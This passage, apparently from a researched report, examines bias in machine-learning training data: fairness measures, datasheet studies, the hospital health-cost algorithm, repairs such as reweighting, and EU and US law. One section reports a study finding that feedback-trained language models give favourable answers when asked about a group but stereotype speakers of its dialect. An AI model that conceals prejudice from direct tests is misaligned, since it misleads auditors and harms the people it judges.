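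In the Broward County data, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Critics argued that ProPublica had set the threshold for "high-risk" too low, but Chouldechova found that the imbalance in error rates persisted when she raised it.

The identity takes the base rates as given, but some of the difference between 51% and 39% may come from policing. A team should therefore audit its labels before accepting that the measures must conflict.

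In hiring, a team might choose among three measures.

| Measure | What must be equal across groups | Reason to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive parity | The share of recommended applicants who can do the job | A recommendation means the same thing for everyone |
| Equal opportunity | The share of suitable applicants whom the model recommends | Suitable people have the same chance |
| Statistical parity | The share of all applicants whom the model recommends | It doesn't depend on labels that may be biased |

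Researchers disagree about when to use each measure. Ceccon and colleagues consider statistical parity especially relevant where reliable labels are hard to get, such as in criminal justice. Chouldechova finds statistical parity hard to justify for predicting reoffending but well suited to employment and university admissions. Equal opportunity makes most sense where the labels are fairly accurate and a missed case does serious harm, as in medical diagnosis.

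The hiring team can't settle the choice by calculation. It could defend equal opportunity by arguing that the worst mistake is to reject someone who could do the job, but it would need better labels than the recruiters' decisions. If it can't get them, it has a reason to prefer statistical parity, and it should explain the drawbacks of that measure if the groups do differ in qualifications.

### Do datasheets help engineers notice?

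These checks are useful only if someone thinks to run them. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) tested whether a datasheet makes engineers more likely to notice a problem. She gave 23 people who worked with or were studying machine learning a fictional job for a jewellery chain, which wanted a system to detect faces on its security cameras, and later to recognise repeat offenders and predict suspicious behaviour.

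The participants received 171 photographs, described as a random sample of the training data. Boyd had deliberately chosen an unbalanced set, in which about 71% of the pictures appeared to show men and 89% white people. She also gave a datasheet to 11 participants, chosen at random. Everyone spent about 25 minutes thinking aloud about whether and how to use the data, without being told that the study concerned ethics. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions and ending with a direct one about ethical or legal problems.

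Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet raised an ethical problem before the interview, compared with four of the 12 without one. This is weak evidence that datasheets help. If the 11 people who raised a problem would have done so with or without a datasheet, random assignment would still have put at least seven of them in the datasheet group about 15% of the time. The count also includes privacy concerns. Five people with a datasheet and four without raised bias in the training data unprompted, which is hardly a difference.

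The study's conditions also made bias easier to notice. The datasheet stated that its source was heavily male and white, which a real datasheet might not do. Boyd ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, when racial bias was in the news.

A direct question worked better than the datasheet. All 12 participants without a datasheet had named at least one problem by the end of the interview. The only participant who never named one had been given a datasheet but did not open it. A manager who asks "Could this data harm anyone?" might therefore get much of the benefit of a datasheet.

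The experiment provides less evidence about what engineers do after noticing a problem, because too few participants volunteered a decision for Boyd to compare the groups. Four participants, all with a datasheet, suggested replacing the dataset, and one without a datasheet considered stopping the project.

Participants who wanted to rebalance the pictures disagreed about the goal. Some wanted the faces to match the shops' customers, others wanted equal numbers from each group, and two wanted whatever mixture would make the system equally accurate for everyone. Two participants considered darkening the skin in existing pictures, though one of them then realised that facial features differ too.

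### What teams do in practice

Someone has to write a datasheet before a team can use it. Heger, Marquis and colleagues interviewed 14 people at one large technology company and asked them to fill in a 51-question datasheet for a dataset they had recently used (*Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, 2022).

The practitioners' records of their datasets were usually scattered among wikis, slides, emails and code. Several considered the code that produced a dataset its best documentation, and many asked a colleague. One said the job was to ship products and that "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork." Most cared mainly about whether company policy allowed them to use a dataset and thought less about whether they should.

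The participants did not connect the questions with possible harm until the interviewers prompted them, sometimes more than once. When asked whether there were tasks for which their dataset should not be used, five gave some version of "no". Another objected to speculating about harm at all, arguing that people could abuse any data. Many wanted software to fill in the answers, which would defeat one of the main purposes of a datasheet.

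Still, most participants came to see documentation as useful, and some said the exercise made them think about other datasets too. The study was not a fair trial of datasheets, because participants had to answer every question at once, in a 15-page form separate from their usual tools. Ten of the 14 also chose data that the company collected continuously, although Gebru's questions are meant for datasets that rarely change.

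Engineers who look for bias may not know what to do with the results. Cinca, Costanza and Musolesi (2025), in *Practitioners and Bias in Machine Learning*, gave a take-home task and exercises to 22 practitioners with limited experience of bias, then interviewed them. They struggled to apply definitions of fairness, to choose a measure that suited the context, and to balance fairness against accuracy. They sometimes relied on their own views rather than the measurements. The researchers recommend tools that make people examine the assumptions behind a measure.

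A team may correctly judge that a dataset is too biased and still be unable to do anything about it. Some practitioners interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) described strong personal ethics but little power within their organisations to act on them.

### Data that nobody can inspect

Most of these checks assume that the team has the data and that there is a manageable amount of it, but neither is true for most language models. Someone who read a web page every minute, eight hours a day, would need about 5,700 years to read a billion pages. A random sample can reveal common problems, but a sample of 10,000 pages would probably miss a problem that appears on one page in 100,000, even though a billion pages would contain about 10,000 examples of it.

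A team would not catch every problem by reading the dataset, because a model can pick up traits from text another model wrote, even when that text looks harmless.

A company that buys a model usually can't see the training data. It can ask the vendor for a datasheet, and test the model on its own cases to compare error rates between groups. That may be enough to reject the model for a given use. But even if the test shows no gap, groups the test left out may still fare worse.

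A language model's outputs are also harder to test than those of a simple hiring model. In *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Plečko (2026) explains that an ordinary predictive model takes the facts about a person as given and supplies only the prediction, while a generative model can also make up the facts. GPT-4o mini did both when it wrote CVs that gave women less experience than men and then scored the CVs.

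Plečko offers a way to separate these effects. Suppose that real men in some occupation earn $5,000 more than real women, but the gap is $8,000 among workers generated by a language model. A researcher takes the experience and education of the real workers and uses the model to generate only their salaries. If the gap is now $6,000, then $1,000 of the extra $3,000 comes from how the model sets salaries. The other $2,000 comes from the experience and education it gives the men and women it generates, and a test that used only real CVs would miss it.

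## Can a biased dataset be repaired?

A team can often repair a biased dataset if it knows what is wrong and can get better information. It can collect more examples, change the label, give some examples more weight, remove a trait, or adjust the model after training. Each repair corrects a particular fault, so the wrong one can leave the bias in place or hide it from the team's tests.

### The health-cost algorithm

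The best-documented repair was to a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. It calculated a risk score from a year of each patient's insurance claims. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

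Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

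The algorithm did not use race. Its maker had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year, because sicker patients usually cost more. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care such as transport and childcare, and to evidence that Black patients trust the health system less and that doctors perceive them differently.

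Checking the algorithm's predictions against its own label would not have revealed the problem, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same. The algorithm was fair by that measure. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*, Obermeyer said that the manufacturer, the hospitals and the doctors had all missed the bias.

Doctors had the final say over most patients but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Their share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with the same scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the most predicted illnesses from the same score bands.

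Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data. The models differed only in their label: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of active chronic conditions.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of all chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
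| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer kept the data and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

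That figure comes from an experiment, and when the study appeared, the manufacturer and the researchers were still hoping to add the improvements to a future version of the product. The experiment also measured success by something close to what the new label was meant to predict, so a large improvement is not surprising. A count of diagnoses is itself a proxy. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) warns that such measures can reflect access to care instead of illness, since a patient who never sees a doctor gets no diagnosis. Obermeyer and colleagues partly addressed this by checking blood pressure and laboratory results, which also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

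### What researchers have learned since

Later work on the same case suggests that a team stuck with a poor label can get better results by leaving out some of the inputs. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic version of the hospital data that the original researchers had released to protect patients' privacy. One model used everything available, including past spending and demographic details, while the other used only the patient's current health. The second model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it selected more Black patients, however many patients were selected in total.

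More information usually helps a model predict its label, but it can make the model worse at predicting the outcome the team cares about. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain this with arrests. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed district. That person probably committed fewer offences, because fewer offences lead to the same record there. But heavy policing also makes another arrest more likely, so a model that predicts arrests will use the district to raise the score of the person who is less likely to offend. The general rule is to drop a feature if, after accounting for the other features, higher values of it are associated with a higher label but a lower true outcome, or the reverse.

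A team may also be able to compare labels with a small share of its data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) tested a tool called AEquity on the health-cost case and reports that 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data, were enough to identify the least biased of the three labels. The tool can only compare labels that someone has recorded.

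### Collecting more data

Collecting more data can repair a dataset that includes too few people from some group, provided the new records are accurate. It is a natural remedy for a face-recognition system trained on too few dark-skinned women. It fails when the new records contain the same errors as the old ones.

Adding data doesn't correct errors in how the data is measured or labeled. A pulse oximeter, for example, estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) reports that the device misses dangerously low oxygen three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Another 10,000 readings from the same device would contain the same error. Dermatologists are also less accurate when they label pictures of skin disease on dark skin, so a team that adds more of these pictures may also need better labels.

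### Reweighting

If a team can't get new data, it can make some of the existing examples count for more in training. Suppose a company has records of 60 men and 40 women who applied for a job, and it hired 32 of the men (53%) and 8 of the women (20%). A common formula gives each example the weight

*w* = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label).

The top of the fraction is the share of examples that would have this combination of group and label if the two were unrelated. The bottom is the share that actually has it. Women are 40% of the applicants and 40% of all applicants were hired, so hired women would be 16% of the data if hiring were unrelated to sex. They are 8%, so each hired woman gets a weight of 0.16 / 0.08 = 2.

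| Applicants | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired women | 8 | 2.0 | 16 |
| Rejected women | 32 | 0.75 | 24 |
| Hired men | 32 | 0.75 | 24 |
| Rejected men | 28 | about 1.29 | 36 |

The weighted hiring rate is now 16 out of 40 for women and 24 out of 60 for men, or 40% for both.

Reweighting can also weaken proxies. In the earlier example of 10,000 applications, CVs that mentioned netball did worse only because most of them came from women. After reweighting, men and women have the same hiring rate, 8.2%, and so do CVs with and without netball. The model therefore no longer learns to mark netball down. But if the recruiters had treated women who mentioned netball more harshly than other women, some of the penalty would remain.

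The formula treats the gap in hiring rates as unjustified. If the men in the sample had more of the skills the job needs, the weights would remove a real difference along with any prejudice. The team can't learn from the formula whether the gap is justified, so it needs other evidence, such as an audit of the labels.

Even if the whole gap is due to prejudice, the weights don't correct any individual label. A woman the recruiters wrongly rejected is still labelled as a rejection. The model also has only eight successful women to learn from, each counted twice. If the recruiters favoured women from their own universities, the weights would strengthen that preference.

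### When balancing fails

A team can balance a dataset perfectly on recorded traits and still get a model that relies on gender. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) removed pictures from the imSitu dataset until each activity showed equal numbers of men and women. They then trained a model whose task was to recognise the activities, not anyone's gender.

To measure how much gender still mattered, they trained a second model to guess the gender of the person in each picture from the activity labels alone. With the balanced labels it was right 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. With the first model's outputs it was right 75% of the time. Before balancing, that figure was 77%, so balancing had made hardly any difference. Balancing had also removed about 40% of the pictures, which made the first model less accurate.

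Wang and colleagues suspect that the pictures contain clues nobody labelled. Suppose children often appear in pictures of cooking, and appear with women more often than with men. A model may associate children with cooking, and so predict cooking more often for women, even if half the cooks in its training data are men. To balance the data fully, a team would have to label children, kitchens, clothing and anything else that differs between the pictures of men and women.

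The comparison probably overstates the problem somewhat. The second model received detailed scores from the first model but only yes-or-no labels from the dataset, and detailed scores can carry more information. Balancing also worked well on Larrazabal and colleagues' X-rays, where the aim was to make diagnosis equally accurate for both sexes. A team that balances its data therefore needs to test the trained model for the specific harm it wants to prevent.

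Wang and colleagues had more success with adversarial training. They trained the image model to recognise activities while making it as hard as possible for a second model to detect gender from the image model's internal calculations. This cut bias amplification by 53% to 67% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points.

### Removing a trait

Deleting race or sex from the data is the simplest repair. It assumes that the remaining columns don't reveal the trait, or that the trait doesn't help predict the label. Deletion achieves little when the label itself is biased. The health-cost algorithm, for example, never had a race column, but its results were still biased.

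Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, use parole as an example. A team can delete ethnicity from the data and keep the number of previous offences, which may reflect biased policing. If the team deletes every column that might be affected, it may have nothing left to predict with. Kusner and Loftus recommend drawing a causal model, a diagram of which facts influence which others, to find where the bias enters. Different diagrams can fit the same data equally well, so the team also needs experiments or expert knowledge to choose between them.

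Keeping race as a variable can do harm too. *From Algorithm to Bedside* notes that doctors' formulas for kidney function, lung function and the risks of childbirth have included corrections for race, and that in many cases these systematically disadvantaged Black patients.

### Adjusting the model afterwards

A team can also leave the data alone and change how it uses the model's scores, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group. This takes little work and no retraining. But the team must know each person's group when it makes the decision, and the law may not allow it to use that information.

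It also assumes that the scores put people in the right order within each group. The hospital could have lowered the threshold for Black patients until enough of them qualified, but it would then have selected the Black patients with the highest expected costs. A very sick patient who rarely saw a doctor could still have missed out. Unlike a new threshold, a new label can change the order of patients within a group, and therefore which of them are selected.

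### Training that hides a bias

Developers of language models often use human ratings to correct bias after pretraining. This can change a model's statements about a group without changing how it treats members of the group.

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 versions of five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave each model short texts in African American English and in standard American English, and asked what the speaker was like. Some of the texts came in pairs with the same meaning, such as one beginning "I be so happy" and another beginning "I am so happy". The prompts never mentioned race.

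When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 favoured words such as "intelligent" and "brilliant". When it had to judge speakers only by their use of African American English, its top five words were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Across the models, the stereotypes attached to the dialect most resembled those Americans had expressed about Black people in a 1933 study. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs, and in hypothetical murder cases they chose the death penalty for them more often.

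The contrast was greatest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models trained with human feedback. Their leading stereotypes were all positive when the question named the group and all negative when only the dialect indicated it. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the feedback taught the models to conceal prejudice. But these models also differ from the older ones in size and pretraining text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of feedback. The result still shows that a model can pass a bias test that names a group yet produce negative stereotypes when given only the group's dialect.

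All 12 models are now old. Elle's 2026 tests of newer ones measured accuracy in African American English, not stereotypes, and Gao and colleagues varied only the applicants' names. Developers could have removed a preference based on names and left one based on dialect, so a team that plans to use a current model on CVs or interviews should test for both.

### Telling a model to ignore race and sex

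A company that uses someone else's language model can't retrain it, but it can tell the model to disregard race and sex. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested how well this works. They adapted 65 scenarios from an earlier dataset, each requiring a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to grant a loan or a promotion. They made eight versions of each scenario, covering two sexes and four racial groups, and a ninth that mentioned neither trait.

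The ninth version shows the model's decision when it has no information about race or sex. Christian and Mazor compared it with the others by measuring the log-odds of a "yes", a scale on which 0 means "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Mentioning race and sex shifted GPT-4.1's answers by 3.85 on average, in one direction or the other. A shift of that size multiplies or divides the odds by about 47, though the final answer might not change if one answer was already nearly certain.

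| Instruction to GPT-4.1 | Average distance from its answer without race and sex |
|---|---|
| None | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 |
| Don't discriminate | 4.85 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 9.24 |

The instructions reduced the average differences between groups, but both GPT-4.1 and a smaller Chinese model, Qwen2.5, continued to favour Black people. Every instruction also moved the answers further from those the models gave when they were not told the person's group. In one scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men by default but disfavoured them when told to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's sex.

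Actually withholding the information worked much better. Christian and Mazor let each model send a question to a fresh copy of itself that had not seen the original. When given the copy's answer to a properly edited question, the models usually adopted it, and the differences between groups were no longer significant. The models were less reliable on their own. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy only 24% of the time, and in a third of those cases it left in a "he" or "she". An employer would do better to remove the information before the model sees it.

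This method has the same weakness as deleting a column. The scenarios differed only in the stated race and sex, so they contained no other clues to either. A real CV might still mention netball, and a real interview might be in dialect.

### What a repair costs in accuracy

Making a model fairer can make it less accurate, as people often object. In the earlier example of the test with a single cut-off, treating the smaller group better raised the overall error from 1% to 5%. The labels in that example were correct, so the extra mistakes were real. If the labels are wrong, a model that matches them less closely can be more accurate about what matters. When Obermeyer and colleagues changed the label from total cost to chronic conditions, their model became worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones.

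Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, make this argument about predicting reoffending. They trained a model on the data behind the COMPAS dispute, then adjusted it so that it classified equal shares of Black and other defendants as high-risk. Measured against the labels in the data, accuracy fell by about 31% for Black defendants and 4.5% for everyone else.

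They also checked the models against later arrests. The adjustment cut the number of Black defendants wrongly rated high-risk from 63 to 2, but raised the number rated low-risk who were later rearrested from 107 to 250. (The article mixes up the names of these two errors, so the descriptions here follow its conclusion.) Critics of fairness adjustments see the second change as a harm to public safety. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that it harms public safety only to the extent that arrests track crime. They cite survey data suggesting that Black Americans account for about 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of drug arrests.

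The reply is persuasive about drug offences but weaker as a general claim. Nobody has data on who actually reoffended, so the study can't show that the adjusted model predicts crime better, or even equally well. Some of those 250 people presumably did commit serious crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that an adjustment could go too far, but argue that it doesn't reduce safety as long as it corrects for no more than the bias in the arrests. Their argument therefore depends on knowing how large that bias is, and estimates of it are rough.

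A 2023 study that Khern-am-nuai co-wrote found a similar pattern in mortgage lending. An adjusted model approved 12,494 Black applicants instead of 4,722, and 6% more applicants of other races. Its false positive rate rose by 362%, but the labels were lenders' past decisions, so a "false positive" was someone the model approved whom a lender had turned down, not someone who had failed to repay. The increase shows how far the model departed from those decisions and is a poor guide to how much money a bank would lose.

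Some repairs may not reduce accuracy. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite work by Emily Black and colleagues, who argue that a prediction problem almost always has several equally accurate models, some of which treat groups more equally than others. A team that stops at the first accurate model won't find the others.

### When no repair helps

Repairing a biased dataset always requires some information that doesn't share its bias. The health-cost algorithm could be repaired because hospitals recorded illness as well as spending. Courts have no equivalent record of undetected crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai conclude that better sampling would not fix the bias in arrest data, and that drug arrests are so skewed that nobody should use them to predict reoffending.

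Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small sample of people or, if that is impossible, simulating it under a range of assumptions. They simulated outcomes for 25,918 people arrested for serious offences in one American county. Leaving out the area of arrest improved the predictions when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and record, but made them worse when they assumed these people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The arrest data could not show which assumption was right, so a team could defend including the area or leaving it out, but could not check its choice.

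A faulty measurement can be just as hard to repair. A team could correct for a pulse oximeter's errors on Black patients if it had blood tests from the same patients to show how large the errors are. Reweighting the readings can't recover the true values without those tests.

Some uses of AI would be unacceptable even with better data. Kusner and Loftus argue that a more accurate model for predictive policing would leave many of the ethical problems of the criminal legal system unsolved. They see a warning sign when a trait such as ethnicity influences nearly every fact in the data, or when earlier attempts to remove a bias failed because people changed their behaviour in response.

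The hypothetical company's hiring records fall in between. Reweighting them won't reveal how the rejected women would have performed. The company could find out more by auditing a sample of the labels, or by hiring some future applicants whom the recruiters would have turned down. If it won't pay for either, it has no sound basis for using the records to choose whom to interview.

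## What do the law and professional codes require?

Most legal duties about biased data fall on companies, not on the engineers they employ. An engineer who trains a hiring model on biased records is rarely personally liable, but her employer may be, and she can cite its legal duties if she objects to using the records. Professional codes of ethics address engineers directly, though few engineers risk a penalty for breaking one.

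### Training data under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has unusually detailed rules on training data, set out in Article 10. The Act's main requirements, including these, cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that filters job applications, assesses people's credit or helps the police. The provider, roughly the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, must follow Article 10.

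Article 10 requires many of the checks that a careful engineer would make anyway. The provider must know where the data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. It must manage how its staff label and clean the data, and state its assumptions about what the data is supposed to measure. It must look for biases likely to cause unlawful discrimination or to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. It must also suit the places and people the system will serve.

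These rules address some faults better than others. The hypothetical company's hiring records may count as representative and free of errors. Their main fault is the label, so the engineer would have to rely on the duties to state assumptions and look for bias.

Article 10 does not ban biased data, set a maximum gap between groups, or specify a measure of fairness. Technical standards are supposed to supply more detail. A provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An employer that uses someone else's system has a narrower duty to make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative.

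Developers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have lighter duties. Since August 2025 they have had to document their training data, including any methods they used to detect bias, and publish a summary of the data. A company that builds a hiring product on such a model becomes the provider of a high-risk system, although it can't inspect most of the data used to train the model. It is unclear how the company would show that this data meets Article 10.

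### Using sensitive data to find bias

A team can't compare a model's error rates for different ethnic groups without information about people's ethnicity. EU data-protection law forbids companies from processing such information unless an exception applies. The ban also covers religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, among other things. It doesn't cover sex or age, so the hypothetical engineer could compare men with women under the ordinary rules for personal data.

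The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the AI Act, widened the exceptions. The original Act let only the providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this to employers and others who use high-risk systems, and to companies that make or use other AI systems and models. The company must meet several conditions:

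- It can't do the job with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- It limits re-use of the data, protects it with measures such as pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), and controls and documents who has access.
- It doesn't pass the data to any other party or let one see it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- It records why it needed sensitive data and why nothing else would do.

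The ban on sharing appears to stop a company from giving the data to an outside auditor. The duty to delete may also mean collecting the data again to check whether a bias has returned.

According to the National Law Review, the EU's data-protection bodies urged in January 2026 that companies use sensitive data to test for bias only where strictly necessary, and the final text includes those words. Article 4a permits the companies it newly covers to run such tests but doesn't require them to. An engineer at one of these companies can cite it to rebut a claim that EU law always forbids the test, but not to insist that the company run one.

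### The delay to 2027 and 2028

Fazlioglu reports in *Rewriting the rules of AI* that the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026. They also postponed the main duties on high-risk systems, which were due to apply six days later. Article 10 will now apply from 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit, policing and the other listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

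The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to the late arrival of both the technical standards and the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the rules. Companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly what the rules required. But the delay leaves a gap, because a system already on the market when the duties begin is largely exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is meant for public authorities.

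In the meantime, employers must still obey older EU laws against discrimination. These cover indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the employer can't justify it as an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. They apply to a model as they would to a written test. Because they concern results, a rejected applicant would have to challenge the model's effects and would have no right under these laws to demand that the company examine its training data beforehand.

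### Disparate impact in the United States

American federal law has no general equivalent of Article 10. It deals with biased hiring data mainly through discrimination suits, which come in two kinds. In a disparate-treatment case, the applicant argues that the employer treated her worse because of her race, sex or another protected characteristic. In a disparate-impact case, she argues that a neutral-looking practice disadvantaged her group without sufficient justification, and she doesn't have to prove that the employer intended to discriminate.

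Disparate impact matters more for biased training data, because a company that trains a model on old hiring records usually doesn't intend to discriminate. The Supreme Court first recognised the claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements excluded Black applicants and employees at a higher rate than white ones, and neither had much to do with job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

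Congress wrote the claim into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. A case that reaches a full decision has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

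Suppose the hypothetical company's model recommends 10% of men and 4% of women, as its recruiters did. The women's rate is 40% of the men's. Under the "four-fifths rule," federal agencies have long treated a rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is a rough guide, and courts also look at whether chance could explain the gap.

The company would then have to show that the model's scores relate to the job, with evidence that people with high scores do the work better. Accurately predicting the recruiters' decisions would not be enough. If the company produced that evidence, an applicant could propose another model, perhaps one trained on the same records with a better label. Emily Black and colleagues argue that a prediction problem usually has several equally accurate models. If they are right, applicants may often be able to find such an alternative,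 but only if they can access the data.

Age claims come under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 (ADEA), which gives employers an easier defence. An employer can win by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

### The federal government turns against disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, had already deleted its guidance on assessing adverse impact from AI tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that the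 EEOC had told its staff to close pending complaints that relied on disparate impact.

On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department went further when its Office of Legal Counsel concluded, in a formal opinion for the EEOC, that the agency's hiring guidelines were unconstitutional (*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, 2026). The guidelines, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978, treat a selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it by showing, with a recognised method, that it relates to the job.

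The opinion's main argument is that the threat of disparate-impact suits pushes employers to discriminate on purpose. Nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so an employer who fears being sued has a reason to adjust its decisions until it selects from each group at similar rates. The opinion's leading example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, did better than others on the fire department's promotion exam, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had broken Title VII by doing so, since it lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

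The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only as a way to expose hidden intent, and it proposes three changes to how agencies apply the law. An employer would need to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Applicants would have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap and produce specific evidence of an equally effective alternative.

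The last two demands have a good deal in their favour, since they resemble requirements already in the statute. The first is much harder to reconcile with the statute. In 1989 the Supreme Court made the employer's defence easier, and Congress responded with the 1991 Act, which says it restores the earlier meaning of "business necessity", a standard that convenience alone does not meet.

Defenders of disparate impact also think the intent test would miss many unfair practices. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court said that disparate-impact liability helps uncover disguised and unconscious prejudice. The intent test could also miss harm from biased training data, because there may be no prejudice to uncover. The health-cost algorithm would have underrated Black patients' illnesses even if nobody intended to harm them. If an employer made a similar mistake with a label, applicants would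 have trouble meeting the opinion's standard of a "significant likelihood of intentional discrimination."

The Justice Department's opinion that disparate-impact theory is unconstitutional does not bind courts or private litigants. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises employers that they can still lose a disparate-impact case and should expect defendants to use the department's arguments. Christopher Patrick, an employment lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, called the opinion "a significant shift in federal posture", not a change in the statute.

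Federal agencies have nonetheless acted on it. The Office of Personnel Management announced that it had removed references to the 1978 guidelines from its own hiring rules. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent a proposal to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review. Withdrawal would leave the statute in place, but employers would lose the federal instructions, including the four-fifths rule, that they have used for decades to check their hiring tests.

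### When a correction is itself unlawful

American law also limits how an employer can repair a biased model. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cut-offs because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a hiring model counts as an employment test, an employer could not accept women at a score of 40 and men at 50, even if this made the model more accurate for both.

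Changing the label is safer, because the new model would apply the same rule to everyone. It is less clear whether an employer may reweight its training examples by sex. The finished model wouldn't need an applicant's sex as an input, but the team would have used sex to build it, and a court that followed the Justice Department's reasoning might object to the team's motive. An engineer who proposes a repair should explain what fault in the data it corrects, such as labeling mistakes found in an audit, because a plan simply to make the numbers equal is more open to challenge.

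The federal government has its own standard for bias in the language models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that tells agencies to buy only models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

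The order cites the example of a model that changed the race or sex of popes, America's founders and Vikings in the pictures it produced. Its developers had tried to make the output more diverse, and the result was historically false. The order attributes this to "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which it calls a destructive ideology that includes manipulating racial or sexual representation in a model's output.

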